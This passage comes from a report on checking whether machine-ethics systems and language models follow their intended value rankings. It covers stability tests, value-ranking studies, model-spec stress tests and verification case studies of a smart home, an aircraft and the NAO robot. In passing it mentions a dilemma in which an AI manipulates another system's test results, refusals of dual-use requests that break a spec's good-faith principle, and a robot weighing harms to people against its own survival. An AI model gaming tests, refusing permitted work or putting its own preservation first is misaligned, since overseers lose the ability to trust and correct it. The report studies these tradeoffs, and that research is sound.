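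ERTS has no reference answers, because Chaudhari wrote the dilemmas to have no obviously correct solution. It mainly measures stability, and a changed decision counts as a failure:

| System | Changed decisions out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 |
| Program that minimises weighted harms | 9 |
| Program that maximises benefits | 11 |
| Program based on virtues | 11 |
| Program with a reward learned from preferences | 22 |
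| Llama 3.2 1B | 55 |

The failures ERTS records are a doubtful measure of a ranking. A perturbation can raise the stated harm of an action by half the scale. If that makes the chosen action the more harmful one, an engine that minimises harm should switch, but ERTS would record the switch as a failure. An engine that always took the first action on the list would never fail. Neither would one that ranked damage to property as worse than injury to people, if it weighted property so heavily that no perturbation changed its choice.

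Chaudhari checked that Gemini did not pick the same option every time, but concedes that it may have based its choices on the description of the dilemma and partly ignored the numbers. In that case, its perfect record would show only that the perturbations hardly affected its answers.

Even as a measure of stability, the record is weaker than it looks. The 250 tests came from 50 dilemmas, with five tests each. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on Gemini's failure rate would be 1.2%, but if failures tend to occur together in the same dilemma, the evidence is closer to 50 independent tests and a limit of 6%. ERTS also cleared Gemini for healthcare, though only eight of the dilemmas concern healthcare. Eight passes are compatible with failure in up to 31% of such dilemmas.

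### Rankings that a language model has learned

A language model receives open-ended text instead of a list of harm outcomes. Its priorities come from training, so they are not written in its code. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Researchers can treat these as something like an intended ranking and estimate the implemented one by presenting the model with conflicts between priorities.

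Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew 16 values from these two documents, including truthfulness, privacy and care. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write more than 10,000 dilemmas and selected 3,000 at random. In one, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude also labelled each action with the values it supports. When a model chooses an action, the values behind it are scored as wins over the values behind the other action, and these results are used to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as in chess.

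Among the leading models of the time, privacy always ranked first or second, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. The models disagreed about care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models of different sizes in the same family usually had similar rankings, but Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Ministral were exceptions, so a result for one model may not hold for others in its family.

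Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which of two values mattered more, in five different wordings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The last column compares the two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Model | Agreement across five wordings, when asked | Agreement across five settings, in dilemmas | Match between the two rankings |
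|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 0.63 | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0.55 | 0.76 | −0.32 |

Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked about their priorities and first when they had to choose. A developer who checked a model's priorities by asking about them would therefore learn little about its choices. Chiu and colleagues also conclude that models are more consistent in their choices than in their stated priorities. The two columns are not quite comparable, because one measures consistency across different wordings of a question and the other across settings, such as healthcare or education. Neither figure shows how a model's choice changes when someone rewords the same dilemma.

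An Elo rating always produces a ranking, even if the choices do not follow a consistent order. In these dilemmas, the rankings depended on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when an action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. A single list averages over such differences. It also does not show how often a higher-ranked value loses to a lower-ranked one, which never happens in a lexicographic ranking.

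For the 6-4-3 engine, such a list looks right even though the engine is wrong. In the 32 cases where only one of the two actions injures the person, the engine avoids that injury 30 times. The equivalent counts are 26 for the animal and 22 for property. Ranking the harms by these counts puts the person first, the animal second and property third, as the designers intended, but leaves out the two cases in which the engine injures the person to protect the animal and property.

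### Comparing models with what their developers wrote

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* measures models' priorities without scoring them against a developer's own. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same 16 values to compare the priorities of several experimental models with those implied by a constitution. Two models whose special training began at the start of pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, reached 75% and 65% agreement. Models trained by other methods reached only 28–32%, which is worse than chance, so their priorities largely reversed the constitution's.

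Another way to test whether a model follows a stated priority is to reverse it. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes experiments with five open models (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-4) and a constitution of 26 clauses covering ten values. The instructions to the model rank one value above another, then reverse the order, while the user's request stays the same. A response breaks the clause if it preserves the value that should have given way.

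This design supplies the reference answer that ERTS lacks, because the tester knows which value should take priority each time. A model that gives the same answer under both clauses cannot be following both. The test works only for priorities stated in the model's instructions. To test priorities that come from training, the developer would have to train a second model with the order reversed.

The largest of these studies looked for faults in the written priorities as well as in the models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that bring two of them into conflict. In one, a manager demands a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. They collected answers to more than 300,000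 such requests from twelve models:

- five of Anthropic's Claude models, namely 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus
- GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, all from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (the answer strongly opposes a value) to 6 (the answer strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

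Zhang and colleagues then checked OpenAI's five models against the company's Model Spec, using Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. An answer counted as compliant unless a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models comply | At least one does not | None complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| all requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| requests on which the twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
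| requests on which OpenAI's five models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The 23.9% in the first row has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the sample is large enough for a precise estimate. But the estimate covers only requests that researchers designed to force a conflict, and does not measure how often OpenAI's models departed from the Model Spec in ordinary use.

The judges add a larger uncertainty. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rejected about 36%. Their agreement was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One answer, for example, outlined a home-school science course that omitted evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because of the omissions. On the requests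 with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's rejection is enough to fail an answer.

Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to the Model Spec. Some requests for information could serve either legitimate research or someone who means harm. Refusing them breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, but answering them breaks the safety rules. If the document does not rank these two requirements, there is no intended choice for the model to match, and testing more models will not create one. For other requests, all five answers complied with the document even though some were much more helpful, so it left the choice between them open.

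These studies support claims about rates, such as how often a named model favoured privacy in a given set of dilemmas. They cannot establish that a model will always put one value above another. Even after 3,000 independent passes, the failure rate on similar requests could still be 0.1%, and users may send very different requests, some designed to make the model fail.

Engineers can get stronger evidence by taking the ranking out of the learned part of the engine. Charisi and colleagues suggest a system that first learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then applies a programmed theory to choose among them. In 2017, they knew of no ethical reasoning system that combined the two approaches. With this design, an engineer could check the programmed ranking on every combination of outcomes and use sampled tests only for the labels that the learned part assigns to actions.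 People could judge each label, such as whether an action would injure someone, without first agreeing on how to rank the harms.

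## Case reports of rankings that were stated wrongly

A programmed ranking can pass a check of every combination of outcomes and still not be the one its designers wanted. Dennis and Fisher report a case from their own work in which a smart home would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night. The program applied its rules correctly, but the rules did not lead to the choice its designers intended.

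### The smart home that would not evacuate

The home ran on Juno, which can judge actions by several moral theories. Here it used the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. Under this principle, a bad consequence may be acceptable as a side effect, but not as the means to a good one.

In Dennis and Fisher's simplified version, the home can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe is worth 10. Four rules connect causes and effects:

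- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if it is daylight or the lights are on.
- People leave the house if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, adds the rule that a fire puts the house in danger.

The home may take an option only if it meets five conditions:

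1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one of its intended consequences is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Dennis and Fisher meant the home to turn on the lights and evacuate. In a dark house on fire, however, every option breaks at least one condition (totals worked out here, with unlisted consequences worth 0):

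| Option | What happens | Total | A condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | people stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| Turn on the lights only | people can see but stay | −1 | 5 |
| Attempt an evacuation only | people cannot see, so they stay | 0 | 5 |
| Do both | people leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 | 4 |

Juno decides whether one consequence is the means to another by checking what would happen without the first. If the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. Having the lights on is therefore a means to their safety. It also has a negative value, so condition 4 rules out the only option that saves anyone.

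Changing the size of the numbers would not help, because Condition 4 depends only on whether a value is negative. The home would still not evacuate if the lights had a value of −0.001 and safety had a value of one million. A test in daylight would not reveal the problem, because people can then leave without the lights.

A reference program written from the five conditions would reject the same four options, so comparing it with Juno would show no error. The designers had misunderstood the theory. Dennis and Fisher write that they "had not fully grasped the conditions" and had overlooked the effect of condition 4.

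Taken literally, the simplified example also rules out using the lights under condition 2, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on. The only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no listed value. Unless leaving is worth more than zero, no option meets condition 3, even in daylight. The full program may have listed people's safety as an intended consequence, which would meet condition 3.

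### A disputed repair

Dennis and Fisher report that the Juno paper's four authors could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be worth 0 and the electricity they use −1.

This satisfies condition 4. If the lights used no electricity, people could still see and leave, so using electricity is a side effect of the rescue. The total is still 9. With people's safety also listed as an intended consequence, turning on the lights and evacuating meets all five conditions. The other three options still break condition 5.

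The repair is not enough for the values in Dennis's slides, where people leaving the house is also worth −1. Leaving is a means to safety, so condition 4 would rule out the evacuation even in daylight. The designers would have to move that −1 to a separate consequence too, such as the disruption to the residents' evening.

The same technique could also permit actions that the principle is meant to forbid. In a well-known thought experiment, a bystander can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing someone into its path. If a designer gives a value of 0 to the trolley hitting the person and lists the person's death as a later consequence with a large negative value, the death counts as a side effect, because the trolley would stop even if the person survived. Condition 4 then no longer forbids the push. The result depends on how finely the designer divides up the consequences,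 so the authors might understandably disagree about the repair.

### What stakeholders would have signed

The smart home error is the basis for Dennis and Fisher's argument, mentioned in the first section, that a system can be wrong even if its stakeholders, the people it affects, approve of it.

A resident asked to approve the home's values would have seen that electricity costs a little, safety matters far more, and people need light to leave a dark house. Each of these is reasonable, and the problem appears only when someone combines them with condition 4 and follows the chain from the lights to the rescue. Dennis and Fisher think many people would miss it, especially people without training in working out the consequences of a reasoning system.

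Dennis and Fisher argue that designers cannot always prevent such mistakes by gathering requirements more carefully, for instance when a system adapts to its users' values over time. It is also unclear who should approve the ranking. Dennis lists identifying the stakeholders as an open problem, and a home's owner might well approve a ranking that a guest would reject.

This example refutes the claim that approval guarantees correctness, but approval can still be useful. Residents could review the system's choices as well as its rules. Anyone who read in the table above that the home is not allowed to turn on the lights and evacuate would object. People can read every choice when there are only four options, but a larger system makes too many, so residents would need to approve general properties for a tool to check.

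### Ranks printed in reverse

Published specifications can also differ from what their authors meant because of simple slips in writing. In the authors' copy of the Ethan paper, which may differ from the publisher's version, Dennis and colleagues give two opposite sets of ranks for the aircraft whose brakes fail:

| Outcome to avoid | Rank in the text | Rank in the code listing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
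| Collision with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Collision with people | 3 | 2 |
| Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The paper's rule for comparing plans treats a higher rank as graver. With the ranks in the text, the aircraft turns left and damages itself and the runway lights. In the listing, however, damage to the aircraft itself has the highest rank. Both turns risk that damage, so under those ranks the aircraft would continue straight on towards the manned aircraft.

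Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the program that ran did not combine the printed ranks with the printed rule. Treating 1 as the gravest rank could explain the left turn, but it would not fit their other code listing, for the aircraft that meets an intruder. In that listing the turn-right rule has rank 2 and a collision with an aircraft has rank 4. If lower numbers were graver, the agent would have returned to base before trying a left turn, but they report that it turned left first. Neither way of ordering the ranks fits both listings and both reported results, so at least one listing probably differs from the program they ran.

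The four verified properties concern the intruder scenario, where the ranks in the listing match those in the text, so the mismatch does not cast doubt on them.

A reader who copied the brake-failure listing would get a reversed ranking that often agrees with the intended one. Four yes-or-no outcomes form 16 possible sets and 120 pairs of sets, and the two rankings disagree on 44 of these pairs (counts calculated for this report). The brake-failure scenario is a good test because the rankings disagree on all three pairs of routes.

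The rule for comparing plans also contains a less harmful slip. Under the first part of the definition, one plan should be better than another if the other violates a concern graver than any violated by the one. The printed formula uses the other plan's concerns on both sides of this comparison, so one of them would have to be graver than every concern in the same set, including itself. This is impossible, so the first part never applies. The second part, which compares the number of violations at each rank, still selects the left turn.

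### Properties that do not match their descriptions

The 2019 paper on the NAO robot has a similar problem in the properties meant to express Asimov's laws. In the accepted manuscript, which may differ from the journal's final version, Bremner and colleagues explain each property in words and give a formula for it. Their sign ≺ compares two tasks on one measure, and they define *t*₁ ≺ *t*₂ to mean that task 1 is preferable. With that meaning, only one of the three formulas matches its explanation. Each applies when the agent has chosen task 1:

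| Property | Requirement in words | Requirement in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| (4), First Law | Task 2 is not better for the human. | Task 1 is not better for the human. |
| (5), Second Law | If task 2 is closer to the objective, task 1 is better for the human. | The same. |
| (6), Third Law | If task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 is better for the human or closer to the objective. | If task 2 is better for the human, task 1 is closer to the objective or safer for the robot. |

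Taken literally, (4) forbids the robot from choosing task 1 on the grounds that it is safer for the human. Counting from the definitions, an agent that follows Asimov's laws would break (4) in 72 of the 216 combinations for two tasks.

Formula (6) swaps the human's danger with the robot's. An agent that obeys the First Law never chooses a task when another is better for the human, so the situation in (6) never arises and the formula holds automatically. Even with (4) corrected, the three formulas would therefore leave the Third Law unchecked, because an agent that ignored danger to itself could satisfy all of them.

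The conflict between (4) and (5) probably comes from the definition of the sign, where the formula contradicts the wording. Property (4) follows the formula, and (5) follows the wording. In words, the preferable task is the one that leaves the human farther from danger, and Bremner and colleagues repeat this meaning in their supplement. But with the 1.5-metre cut-off, the formula ranks a task that leaves the human 0.8 metres from danger above one that leaves the human 1.9 metres away.

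The three properties also refer to a belief named "current_plan", but the agent's rules record its choice as "current_task". If the agent never has a belief named "current_plan", all three properties hold whatever it chooses. The fourth property, which requires the agent to choose something, correctly uses "current_task".

None of this shows that the robot's program was wrong. In the trials, the robot stopped the human before they reached danger, which it would not have done using the printed definition of the sign. That formula could not have affected the AJPF check either, because the verification environment supplied the results of the comparisons. A reader would need the verification files that Bremner and colleagues archived to find out which properties AJPF checked.

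Engineers can catch many such slips by trying each property on small agents whose behaviour they already know. An agent with the intended ranking should pass every property, so a failure would reveal the error in (4). An agent that ignores its own danger should fail the Third Law property, so a pass would reveal the error in (6). With only 216 combinations for two tasks, both tests would take almost no time. The tests would need to use the same formulas that appear in print, ideally copied automatically from the verification files.

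### Preferences that a strict order cannot express

Sometimes designers know what ranking they want, but their language for writing rankings cannot express it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own language in the 2015 paper on the Java decision engine. Their example, mentioned in the first section, is a robot that moves "too close" to a human to prevent its own destruction.

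The engine compares outcomes for humans first, so it rejects this move if staying put would harm no human. Giving a score of 0 to moving too close would save the robot, but the engine would then not penalize crowding people at other times either.

The difficulty comes from ranking all harms to humans above all harms to robots. A strict order of individual harms could place the robot's destruction between them:

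1. a person falls into the hole
2. a person is in a collision
3. the robot is destroyed
4. the robot moves too close to a person
5. the robot is in a minor collision

The existing engine could probably follow this order if the designer divided "human" and "robot" into separate types for serious and minor harms. Its precedence list would then be serious harm to humans, serious harm to robots, minor harm to humans and minor harm to robots. The simulator would also have to label its predictions with these four types.

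But no strict order can make the answer depend on how many people are affected. Designers might accept crowding one person to save the robot, but not crowding ten. If the robot's destruction ranks as worse than crowding, the robot may crowd any number of people to save itself, and under the opposite ranking it must accept destruction to avoid crowding even one person.

A weighted sum can express this preference. If crowding scores 1 for each person and the robot's destruction scores 5, the robot saves itself when it would crowd four people or fewer, and accepts destruction when it would crowd six or more. With five, the two actions tie. Here the designers intend lesser harms to add up and outweigh a graver one, which was a fault in the delivery robot's 6-4-3 engine. An exhaustive check can confirm either behaviour, but someone has to say which one is right.

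Dennis and colleagues say the 2015 language is also limited because it judges an outcome equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to cause trouble for robots in the home, where privacy and reporting often conflict. For example, a resident may want a robot to report that they have fallen and cannot get up, but not what they watched on television. A fixed order would either prevent both reports, by putting privacy first, or allow both, by putting reporting first. Designers who have to choose between them will misstate what they want, even if the program follows that order perfectly.

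### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher respond to these problems by separating two kinds of property, one for verification and one for validation. Checking the first kind usually shows that the program always chooses the least bad option according to its theory or ranking. Checking the second kind tests the rules themselves on scenarios where people agree on the correct action.

Their three systems show why both checks are needed. The properties for the NAO robot concern only the implementation. For the uncrewed aircraft, they used the emergency landing to test whether the ethical concerns and their order produced the behaviour they wanted. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. A home that applies all five conditions correctly passes the implementation check but fails this one.

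In her slides, Dennis further divides the scenario properties, separating "sanity checking", which covers overriding safety concerns and legal constraints, from the study of specific cases. The distinction is useful because a general safety rule can cover situations that nobody thought to describe. A rule to evacuate in a fire applies to every combination of light, time and activity in the model, whereas a single case about a fire at midnight would miss a fire on a dark winter afternoon.

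A general rule can also be wrong. A home that always evacuated its residents during a fire would endanger them if the only way out led through the fire, when they may be safer in a closed room. A model that records only whether there is a fire cannot distinguish this case from an ordinary evacuation. A counterexample therefore shows that the program and the property disagree, and the designers still have to decide which one to change.

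### When there is no agreed answer

One objection to checking scenarios is that the best-known examples in machine ethics are dilemmas, and if nobody can define the right output, it is hard to see what a verifier should check. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's most famous case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that people disagree about the answer to many such problems, and that small differences in presentation change their judgments.

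However, a scenario check needs agreement only about the scenarios it includes. The website Machine Ethics describes a design method that also starts from agreement. Developers first find cases where people generally agree on the preferable action. They identify the ethically relevant features and duties in those cases, then derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict.

Suppose any of three programs could control a trolley's switch. Program A minimises deaths, B diverts the trolley only if this kills nobody, and C never diverts it. If the other track is empty, almost everyone would agree that the program should divert the trolley to save the five people in its path. A and B do so, but C doesn't and fails the check. The check rules out C without settling whether to kill one person to save five.

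A diverts the trolley when one person is on the other track, and B does not. Testing more scenarios with agreed answers, such as the empty track, cannot show which of them is right. Adding the disputed case to the checks would only make one side's answer look like a technical requirement. Deriving a principle from the agreed cases does not settle the dispute either, because different principles can fit all of those cases and still give different answers to the disputed one.

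Model checking can still establish which answer a program gives and whether it always gives that answer. A manufacturer that published its choice could use model checking to show that its machines follow it. People who object to the choice could then argue about the machines' actual behaviour, and do so before anyone is in danger.
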